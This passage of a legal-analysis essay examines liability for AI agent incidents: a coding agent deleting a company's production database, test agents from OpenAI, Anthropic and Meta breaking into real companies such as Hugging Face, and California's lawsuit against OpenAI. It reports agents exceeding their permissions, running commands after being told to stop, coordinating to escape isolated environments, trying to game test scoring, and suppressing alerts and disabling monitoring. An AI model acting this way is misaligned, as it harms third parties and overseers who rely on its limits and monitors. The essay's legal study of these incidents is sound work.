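PocketOS could most easily make a claim against the companies it paid, but it could recover little under their standard terms. A court would apply the version of those terms that PocketOS had accepted by April 2026, although this section describes the current ones.

Under the *Terms of Service* of Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, users bear all the risks of relying on the tool's suggestions. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, dates that warning to June 2025, ten months before the deletion. Under a separate clause, anyone who switches on the feature that runs code without asking the user first accepts the risk of data loss and is "solely responsible" for the effects. Crane does not say whether PocketOS had switched the feature on. If PocketOS had not, and Cursor ran the command without approval anyway,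 that clause would not protect Anysphere, although the rest of the terms still might.

PocketOS probably had no contract with Anthropic, because it used Claude through Cursor. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* would then matter mainly to Anysphere, if it had to pay PocketOS and wanted some of the money back. (A buyer of Anysphere's size may have negotiated its own terms.)

Railway's liability depends largely on which plan PocketOS had, which Crane does not mention. Railway's summary of its standard *Terms of Service* lists a cap on damages and a duty for customers to protect their credentials. Its *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026), for larger customers, is more detailed.

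| | Anysphere (Cursor) | Anthropic | Railway (enterprise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's duties | Evaluate suggestions; provide safeguards for code that runs automatically | Evaluate outputs and decide when a person should review them | Keep separate backups |
| Losses excluded | Indirect losses, including lost profits | Indirect losses, including lost profits and data | Lost data, delays in recovering it, lost profits |
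| Most it will pay | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Twelve months' fees | Twelve months' fees |
| Where to bring a dispute | Courts in two Texas counties | Arbitration, in San Francisco for American customers | Courts in San Francisco |

PocketOS could not avoid the limits by suing for negligence instead of breach of contract, because they apply to both. If PocketOS paid $200 a month for Cursor, Anysphere would owe it at most $1,200. Railway's enterprise agreement also promises a credit when a defect makes its service unavailable. Even if losing the database counted as unavailability, a 30-hour outage would mean about 95.8% availability over a 30-day month, and the credit would be a quarter of that month's fee.

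PocketOS might avoid Railway's limits on liability by proving gross negligence, an extreme lack of care, because the enterprise agreement makes an exception for it. Its best evidence would be that Railway gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion but gave programs no time. Railway could answer that automated systems had long relied on the API working this way, that its *Backups* page warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and that it kept the off-site copies that saved the data. Railway's conduct looks more like ordinary carelessness than gross negligence.

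Cursor's marketing might give PocketOS another way around the limits. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from destroying live systems. A disclaimer is less likely to protect a seller that misstated a fact about its product, but PocketOS would have to show that the statement was false and that PocketOS relied on it. The word "can" would help Anysphere, because saying that guardrails can stop these commands is not a promise that they always will.

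### Claims outside the contracts

The limits in Anthropic's terms would not bind PocketOS if it never agreed to them. But without a contract, PocketOS would have to sue Anthropic in tort, where the rule on pure economic loss would be an obstacle. The deletion injured nobody and left Railway's machines in working order. PocketOS lost working time, income and, for two days, information.

PocketOS could argue that the deleted data was its property and that its lost income therefore resulted from property damage. The OECD's incident monitor classifies the event as harm to property, but its labels have no legal force. American courts have not settled when lost data counts as damaged property. The EU's new product liability rules cover destroyed data only if it was not used for professional purposes.

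The car-rental firms are in an even weaker position. They paid PocketOS for a booking system and had no contract with Anysphere, Anthropic or Railway. Their losses, from turned-away customers, refunds and staff hours, are typical pure economic losses. Courts are wary of such claims because one mistake can lead to an almost endless chain of financial losses. For example, a traveller who could not collect a car might have missed a business meeting, and the person they were due to meet might have lost a sale.

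California's Supreme Court has ruled both ways on claims for lost income. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), it rejected claims by businesses that lost income after a gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood. In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), it allowed an airport restaurant to sue a building contractor over a late renovation, although the contractor's agreement was with the county that owned the building. A rental firm would compare itself to the restaurant. But the contractor knew whose premises it was renovating, while Railway hosts databases for many businesses and may have known nothing about PocketOS's customers.

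That leaves PocketOS as the firms' most promising defendant. It had agreed to provide them with a service and didn't, and they could point to the stray token and the three-month-old backup. PocketOS's own terms might limit what it owes. If they don't, it could have to compensate the firms in full and recover almost nothing from its suppliers.

PocketOS might also end up paying if a rental firm sued Railway directly and won. Railway's enterprise customers must reimburse it for losses from outsiders' claims that result from the customer's negligence, so Railway could try to recover the money from PocketOS if PocketOS was on those terms.

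### Dividing a loss of $100,000

Suppose the deletion cost PocketOS $100,000, including compensation for its customers, and no contract prevented a court from dividing this sum by comparative fault. No court has done this for a coding agent, so the figures below are only estimates. The first row uses the facts as Crane and Railway describe them, and each later row changes one fact.

| Facts | PocketOS | Anysphere | Anthropic | Railway |
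|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $35,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $40,000 |
| Cursor, not PocketOS, created the token and left it in the file | $20,000 | $35,000 | $5,000 | $40,000 |
| PocketOS, not Railway, chose to store the backups on the same volume | $55,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Anthropic, not Anysphere, advertised the safeguards | $35,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $40,000 |

Railway has the largest share in the first row because it could have prevented the loss most easily. It already had a 48-hour delay and only needed to apply it to the API, and its slow response prolonged the outage. PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could read it and had no recent copy of its data anywhere else. Anysphere built Cursor, the tool that sent the command, and had advertised protection against such commands. Anthropic supplied a general-purpose model and had no control over the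 token, the backups or Cursor's confirmation steps. Someone who thinks a model should never delete anything unasked would give Anthropic a larger share.

The token and the backups affect how damages are divided more than the promise of safeguards does. Whoever left the token in the file gave the agent the means to do damage, and whoever chose where to keep the backups made it possible for a single command to delete everything. The promise matters less because it harms the customer only by encouraging misplaced trust. It would matter more if PocketOS could show that it gave up some other protection because of the promise.

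The third row also shows that whether PocketOS recovers anything can depend on which state's law applies. Anysphere's terms specify Texas law, under which a claimant who bears more than half the blame recovers nothing for negligence. With 55% of the blame, PocketOS would therefore get nothing from Anysphere. Railway's enterprise agreement specifies California law, which would only reduce the award.

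The contracts would reduce what PocketOS could recover on the facts of the first row. If PocketOS paid Anysphere $200 a month and Railway $500 a month, the caps would cut Anysphere's share from $20,000 to $1,200 and Railway's from $40,000 to $6,000. Anthropic would probably owe nothing because of the rule on pure economic loss. PocketOS would recover at most $7,200 and bear the other $92,800. If the exclusion for lost data applied, it would not recover the $6,000 from Railway.

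### How much blame the user deserves

PocketOS knew which data its business needed, and it could have kept a recent copy where the agent could not reach it. Railway's documentation advises customers to set up backups and practise restoring them. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, criticised Railway's tokens but also asked why PocketOS had stored one in its code. The Freedom of the Press Foundation concluded that users should stay in control of their agents. A vendor that charges a few hundred dollars a month also cannot insure every customer's whole business without charging much more, and careful customers would then pay for careless ones.

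Some users accept the blame when an agent deletes their data. In March 2026 a Claude Code agent deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, while trying to remove duplicates that it had created by mistake. Chandler reports that the founder, Alexey Grigorev, blamed himself for relying too much on the agent. Grigorev then added backups in more places, daily restore tests and protection against deletion, but did not change the agent.

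PocketOS can argue that a small company could not reasonably have known that a token made for web domains could also delete a database. Railway admits that the process did not make this obvious. PocketOS had used an expensive model, written safety rules for the agent and chosen a tool whose maker advertised guardrails. Railway could protect every customer with one change to its software, whereas each customer would have had to discover the danger alone. Railway was also encouraging customers to connect AI agents to its platform, and Crane says that it promoted a new way to do so the day before the deletion.

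The suppliers would also find it hard to argue that they could not have foreseen the damage. Crane cites an incident from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands anyway. Cooper first responded to the PocketOS deletion by saying that it should not be possible and that Railway had "evals", or tests, for this. He may have meant tests of Railway's own AI agent, but the remark suggests that the company had thought about the danger. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy expects that jurors may see an agent's unexpected conduct as a foreseeable result of poor safeguards.

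The case against PocketOS is strongest on the backups. Any company that stores other firms' bookings should keep a recent copy with a second provider, whether or not it uses AI, because a hacker could also have deleted the volume, or an employee by mistake. The case is much weaker on the token, because Railway designed the permissions and the screen that didn't explain them. PocketOS should bear a substantial part of the loss, but under the contracts it would bear nearly all of it.

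Crane wrote during the outage that he had contacted lawyers. News coverage shows no lawsuit or settlement over the deletion, and after the restoration he said he wanted to work with Railway to improve its tools. The restoration reduced the loss, and the caps would make a lawsuit expensive compared with what it could win. Most small companies that lose data this way face the same problem, so courts may take a long time to rule on such a case.

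## Test agents that broke into outside companies, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Unlike PocketOS, which chose to use a coding agent and accepted terms from Cursor's maker and from Railway, the companies that test agents broke into during 2026 took no part in the tests. At least two learned of the intrusion only when the developer contacted them. The companies' claims would depend mainly on negligence. California's lawsuit against OpenAI instead relies on laws that protect the public as a whole.

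### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that it had made the models less likely to refuse and run them without the filters that block dangerous activity in its public products, to measure the most they could do. The agents were supposed to work separately, in an isolated environment without direct internet access.

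OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave messages for one another and then, on 8 July, a way onto the internet. They entered Hugging Face's systems by exploiting flaws in its software and using login credentials that people had left exposed online.

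The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could pass off a cheated answer as a real one. They had guessed wrong about the scoring, and OpenAI says the attack did not improve their results.

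Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and many of them recognised that it was outside their task. Some refused to take part. One reasoned that its instructions covered the target program, "not external HF", and paused, but continued after another agent posted "GO". An agent has no authority to approve another agent's break-in, so the attack was still unauthorised.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face, took full control of at least one machine, collected internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data into public datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events in the attack, but no evidence that the attacker tampered with the public models and datasets on its platform.

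The dates matter for liability because OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test, and they decide it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have gained administrator-level control of an internal service, and take it offline |
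| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by AI agents of unknown origin |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role to the public |

Nearly everything known about the warnings comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days in total at the company and focused on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. They did not examine what happened in May or the company's own investigation. A claimant would need internal messages and testimony to find out who understood the warnings and who decided to carry on.

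### The Anthropic and Meta incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation while looking for a flag. The outside evaluator Irregular had supplied the test environments. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

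In one case, the invented company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. The model attacked the real company in four separate runs, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the last case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

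Anthropic later found a fourth incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that it happened in January but did not come to light until August, and that the same evaluator had built all four tests. Victims of such an intrusion might not learn for a long time that they have a claim.

On 5 August, Meta disclosed a similar break-in by its Muse Spark 1.1 model. In a statement quoted by Shepparton News, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving the model internet access. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model also changed the victim's internal systems. Those changes could make the victim's loss easier to prove than if the model had only read or copied data.

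Blaming Irregular might help Meta, because a company that hires an independent contractor is not usually liable for the contractor's carelessness. Courts make exceptions for unusually dangerous work, and testing a model's ability to break into computers could qualify. Meta would also remain liable for any carelessness of its own. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questions how Meta authorises weaker safeguards during tests. If Meta handed over a model with weaker safeguards without checking where it would run, Meta would have made a mistake too.

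### When an agent "believes" its target is simulated

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend. The models had been told that they could not reach anything outside the exercise. This plausibly explains much of what they did, but it would be a poor defence to a negligence claim, which concerns what the people at Anthropic and Irregular did.

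If a film company hands an actor a loaded gun and says it is a prop, the actor's honest mistake may excuse the actor but not the company that caused the mistake. An AI agent cannot be a defendant, so in its case nobody is in the actor's position.

The false belief could strengthen the victim's case, because Anthropic wrote the untrue sentence about internet access that removed a reason for caution. Anthropic says that careful checks of the connection before the tests would have helped expose the problem, and that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly listed which systems it could attack. Excusing developers because of a model's false belief would also give them a reason to tell every model that its surroundings were simulated.

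The belief that they were in a simulation also does not fully explain the models' actions. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and continued. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided that it must be in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year 2026. A claimant could use these transcripts to argue that the models could not reliably judge what was real and that no other safeguard protected outside companies.

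The agent's belief may matter more under computer-crime laws, many of which require intent. It could also affect how Anthropic and Irregular divide a loss, because the belief and the open connection both came from the same misunderstanding. Whoever was supposed to confirm that the machines were offline should pay more.

OpenAI is in a different position because many of its agents recognised that Hugging Face was a real company and outside their task. This shows that OpenAI could not rely on the agents to stop when they recognised that they had gone too far, but it does not make the incident a deliberate attack by the company.

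### A negligence claim by an outside company

Hugging Face, the best-documented victim, may have an advantage over the others because OpenAI was its customer, and a contract between them might support a separate claim. The security company that ran Claude's package may have had no contract with Anthropic. Without a contract, either company would have to prove every element of negligence.

OpenAI's best argument on *duty* is the rule on pure economic loss. It would cite the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, but the businesses there lost money because the leak drove their customers away. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's own systems and took control of one of its machines. The risk of endless claims is also smaller, because the agents broke into only a few organisations. A court could accept a duty to those organisations and still reject a claim from a start-up that lost a day's work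 while Hugging Face made repairs.

Hugging Face would then have to show that OpenAI failed to take *reasonable precautions*. OpenAI did take some precautions by keeping the agents in isolated environments and having security staff who responded to alerts. It could argue that the agents got out only by finding previously unknown flaws in another company's software. It could also argue that a test of what a model can do is useless if safeguards prevent the model from doing it, and that the public benefits when a developer learns what a model can do before releasing it.

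The point about safeguards is a good reason to switch off refusals and filters, but not monitoring, because a monitor that only alerts staff does not make a model less capable. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning and used them on much of its other work, but it acknowledges that they were not running on these tests. OpenAI could also have kept the tests on hold after 5 July until it understood how agents had taken over an internal service, but it resumed them two days later. This is probably Hugging Face's strongest argument, because a delay would have been a small burden on OpenAI compared with the harm it risked by resuming.

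OpenAI has since required such monitoring for tests of its stronger models that use tools. American courts generally do not accept later improvements as proof of earlier carelessness, because doing so would discourage companies from making them. Hugging Face could still prove that the monitors existed in July and that OpenAI had not switched them on for the test.

On *foreseeability*, OpenAI would emphasise that the attack was new. It called the attack "unprecedented" in July, and few people would have predicted that hundreds of agents meant to work alone would organise themselves to attack another company. But the relevant danger is an agent leaving its test environment and entering someone else's systems, and by early July OpenAI had evidence that agents were reaching the internet and taking control of internal services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*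 (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several such warning signs.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Even if that is true, it would not help much in court, because the law usually treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. Otherwise, a company could protect itself by keeping its teams from talking to each other.

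Anthropic has a better argument about foreseeability. Its earliest incidents, in January and April, came before the public disclosures of July, and it says it did not know that the machines were online. But a wrong network setting is an ordinary mistake, and a company can check for one without predicting how an AI model will behave. The foreseeability defence is weaker for later tests because the risk is "no longer hypothetical", as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote after Anthropic's disclosure.

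The attack would not have happened without the test, but to prove *causation*, Hugging Face would have to connect its loss to something careless, such as the missing monitors. OpenAI has helped it by estimating that its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI could reply that this estimate concerns the system as it was in August, after the company had studied the incident, and that the July version might have missed the signs. It could also argue that staff might not have acted on an alert, since they had received one about ExploitGym on 27 June and let the test continue. But that argument would hurt OpenAI as much as help it, because ignoring an alert can also be careless.

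OpenAI could also blame others for the break-in. Users had left credentials exposed, and both Hugging Face's software and the software meant to contain the agents had flaws. Such weaknesses do not normally excuse whoever is responsible for a break-in, especially when the intruder was looking for them. But Hugging Face could receive less compensation if a reasonable company would have fixed the flaws or limited what an intruder could reach from one server.

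OpenAI has the most room to dispute the element of *recoverable loss*. Hugging Face rebuilt machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and had staff working day and night. These are costs of repairing its own systems, so they are easier to recover than lost sales. But OpenAI could argue that even the repairs were pure economic loss, because the hardware still worked and the original data remained. It could also refuse to pay for improvements, since Hugging Face added stricter controls and a faster alert system.

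Hugging Face has not published how much it spent on repairs. If it spent $2 million and a court assigned it 20% of the blame, it would receive $1.6 million. People whose private data the agents copied would probably find it harder to recover anything, because they still have the data and would need to show what losses the exposure caused them.

### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state claims that OpenAI is a public nuisance and that it has violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim requires California to show that it lost money itself, so pure economic loss is much less of an obstacle.

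A *public nuisance* is an unreasonable interference with something the whole public is entitled to, such as health or safety. Blocking a road and polluting a river are typical examples. Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said that AI agents could hack into the power grid (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*). A public nuisance claim suits this kind of danger because a court can order a company to end a nuisance before anything worse happens.

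OpenAI has two good answers. First, its agents attacked a private company and a few accounts on other services, while an attack on the power grid is only a possibility. Second, it has shut down the research model and replaced much of the test environment, so it can argue that there is little left for a court to stop.

Courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance law applies. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply public nuisance law to a drug company's marketing of opioids. *ConAgra* helps Bonta because liability in that case depended on what the companies knew. But the lead was already in many homes, whereas Bonta's claim mostly concerns future danger.

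The *Unfair Competition Law* forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. California alleges that OpenAI promised strong safeguards while testing models it knew were dangerous in an environment it knew was flawed. In its defense, OpenAI could cite a passage of the complaint, quoted by Smalley, in which California accepts that the company puts safeguards on the models it releases and says that it removes them for training and experiments. If OpenAI's promises were only about its products, they may have been true. The deception claim will therefore depend on the wording of those promises and on whether a reasonable reader would have thought they covered research too. California can still argue that the testing was unfair, even if nobody was deceived.

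Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and the warnings in OpenAI's technical report support that claim. According to Boone, the complaint cites an October report in which OpenAI said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

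According to Smalley, California alleges that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office of more than 80 occasions on which the company lost control of its agents during testing. News reports do not describe each occasion. The state says it cannot give a full account because OpenAI refused to provide details and answered subpoenas largely with material it had already published. Without a definition of "loss of control", these occasions could include anything from an agent opening a blocked web page to a serious break-in. OpenAI said in July that it had found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

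California wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it operates, give up profits from the alleged practices, return money to people and organisations, and pay civil penalties. Hugging Face may not recover much from the request to return money. Under this law, courts usually order a company to return what it took from someone, and OpenAI never received the money that Hugging Face spent on repairs.

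OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri pointed to the published reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misbehaviour by agents, and said that the company would continue to work with the attorney general. The Anthropic and Meta incidents support the point about other labs, but it is only a partial defence, because a court can find a whole industry careless. The case is only weeks old, and no court has decided whether the state's allegations are true.

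### What counts as one violation

The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. The figures below only illustrate possible counting methods, and California has not necessarily proposed any of them.

| If one violation is | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The whole attack on Hugging Face | 1 | $2,500 |
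| Each alleged loss of control | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack | about 700 | $1.75 million |
| Each recorded action in the attack | about 17,000 | $42.5 million |

Counting every recorded action would be hard to justify. Many of the 17,000 were small steps towards the same result, and an attack that did more damage in fewer steps would bring a smaller penalty. Counting the 80 occasions is more natural, but the resulting $200,000 would be a small penalty for a company of OpenAI's size.

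The deception claim could be worth far more. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about misleading encyclopaedia sales, California's Supreme Court based the number of violations on how many people had heard the false claims. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. If a court found that OpenAI had deceived 100,000 Californians and counted one violation for each, the maximum penalty would be $250 million, or $2,500 per person. A judge can set a lower amount per violation and must consider how serious the conduct was. The money would go to public funds, not to Hugging Face.

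### Why Hugging Face has not sued, and what others have done

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has called the attack a crime, and the company reported it to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. But Delangue has chosen not to sue. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, thought Delangue was hinting that the company is not big enough to take on the leading AI developers in court. Delangue also called OpenAI a good partner and said the two companies were having "good conversations".

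Delangue asked for $100 million of computing power to help Hugging Face's community build defences against cyberattacks. He also asked for the complete records of what the agents had done, which TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) describes as part of a demand for "radical transparency". OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026). It did give Hugging Face access to a programme that lets defenders use its models for security work, and it later published its technical report.

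This approach makes sense whatever Delangue's reasons. If Hugging Face sued, it might recover the cost of repairs after years of argument over pure economic loss, and OpenAI's lawyers would examine every weakness in its security. The computing power would probably be worth far more than any damages. But a private settlement would leave no ruling for the next victim to rely on, and that victim might be a smaller company with nothing that OpenAI wants.

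In September a nonprofit called LASST sued OpenAI over the attack and asked a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, quotes LASST's argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" and reports that OpenAI considers the case without merit. LASST may have to explain how the attack harmed it before a court will hear the claim. An attorney general acting for the public does not face this difficulty in the same way.

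California's case appears to be the first by a state over the Hugging Face attack, but other states had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, with claims including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's maximum. By November, at least eight states had sued over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide.

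Those cases could produce the first rulings on whether strict liability or public nuisance applies to an AI model. They concern conversations with ChatGPT, though, so they will not settle who pays when an agent breaks into a company. OpenAI may argue in those cases that users chose to rely on what the chatbot told them, but it could not make that argument about Hugging Face, which had not asked the agents for anything.

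## A computer worm, a trading program and the question of intent

Delangue called the attack on Hugging Face a crime, and it would have been one if a person had deliberately done the same things. But the main American and British hacking offences require intent or knowledge, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. Long before AI agents existed, courts dealt with programs that behaved in ways their makers did not expect, but in those cases a person had chosen the behaviour that mattered most in court.

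### The worm that spread too fast

In the autumn of 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year doctoral student at Cornell, wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to show how weak computer network security was, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the ruling in his case by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. The worm could get into a computer through flaws in two common programs, through trust between linked machines or by guessing passwords. Morris meant it to spread widely, use little computing time and go unnoticed.

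The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, because several copies would slow the computer down and reveal the worm. Morris feared that other programmers would block the worm by making their machines falsely report a copy, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one. He badly underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machine. After he released it on 2 November, computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research facilities. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing it, but the network was too clogged to deliver them in time.

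A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The 1986 version of the Act applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes damage. Morris argued that the prosecution also had to prove he intended the damage. The Second Circuit disagreed, mainly because the 1984 version had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, and Congress had then changed the wording to put "intentionally" before the access alone.

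Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his permission, since he could lawfully use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court answered that he had used holes in the email program to break in, not to send email, and had designed the worm to enter computers where he had no account.

*Morris* would be a strong precedent against someone who sent an agent into a stranger's system and was surprised by how much it destroyed, because Morris chose to send his worm into other people's computers. It is weaker against OpenAI, which told its agents to attack targets inside a test and did not expect them to enter Hugging Face.

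### A trade at 250 times the market price

A program can also do exactly what its author wrote, but in a situation the author never imagined. This happened in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that needed little human involvement. The software calculated its prices from other traders' orders. Its main author, the B2C2 director Maxime Boonen, gave it a fixed "deep price" of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, to use when there were too few orders to calculate from.

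In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to its own trading program, which supplied most of the orders on the exchange. The exchange ran short of orders. Quoine's system then calculated that two customers trading with borrowed money might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. This was B2C2's deep price, about 250 times the market rate. In 13 trades, the system charged the customers' accounts about 3,090 bitcoin for 309 ether.

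Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine relied on the rule of unilateral mistake, under which a contract can fail if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side knew it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

The majority held that if a program is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input, a court should look at what the programmer knew when writing it. The court should also consider anything the programmer or the person running the program learned before the contract was made. Otherwise, someone could discover a mistake and leave the program running to profit from it.

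Boonen had chosen the deep price to keep the software working and to protect B2C2 if an unexpected trade went through, not to exploit mistakes. The next morning he sent Quoine an email with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown", but what he realised after the trades was legally irrelevant. B2C2 therefore won its contract claim. The majority also ruled for B2C2 because it thought the customers had been wrong only about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the contract.

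Jonathan Mance dissented. He thought the court should consider what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and that such a trader would obviously have concluded that something had gone badly wrong. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and he argued that nobody should have to accept whatever they do when they malfunction.

### When nobody wrote the choice

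The majority's rule works only if somebody chose the program's output in advance. Boonen had entered the price himself, so the trial judge could hear his reasons. No programmer at OpenAI wrote a command to enter Hugging Face, and questioning the people who trained the model would not reveal that any of them had chosen that plan. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for cases where a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own". The law firm Kingsley Napley (2019) thought the case might have been much harder if the computer had set the price limits itself.

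The rule was workable in *Quoine* because a person had picked the disputed price for a reason. Determinism is not quite the right dividing line, because a developer can set up an AI model to give the same output for the same input without having chosen that output.

Suppose a factory's AI purchasing agent finds a £250,000 machine listed for £1,000 because the seller typed the wrong price, and buys it. If only a programmer's knowledge counts, the factory can keep the machine, because no person there knew of the mistake. If an employee had noticed the error and rushed to buy, the contract would have been at risk. Two critics of the first *Quoine* ruling, whom the Court of Appeal quotes, warned that companies could escape the rule on mistakes entirely by letting algorithms make their contracts. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* also raises the question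 of whose state of mind matters when no person takes part. Mance's test handles the purchase better, because the seller would only have to show that a reasonable buyer who saw the listing would have recognised the error.

That test is suitable for reversing a windfall, but it would be a harsh basis for a criminal conviction because it would punish people for what they would have known if they had been watching. That is close to punishing negligence. The period *Quoine* covers is more useful for criminal cases, because staff who discover that an agent is breaking into outside systems and leave it running are much more blameworthy than staff who never find out.

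SCL's *Explainable machine learning* (2020) quotes a remark by the UK Supreme Court that judges are used to finding the "governing mind" of a company and will be able to do the same for robots. This seems premature, because a company's governing mind is one or more people, such as its directors, and evidence can show what they intended. But when an agent chooses its own steps, there may be no person who intended the one that caused the harm.

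### An agent that shops for its user

The leading American ruling on AI agents and hacking came in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can search for products and buy them. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that, before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed on Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won an injunction, an order to stop, in March 2026.

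On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the injunction. Its reasoning depended on how the Assistant works. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers.

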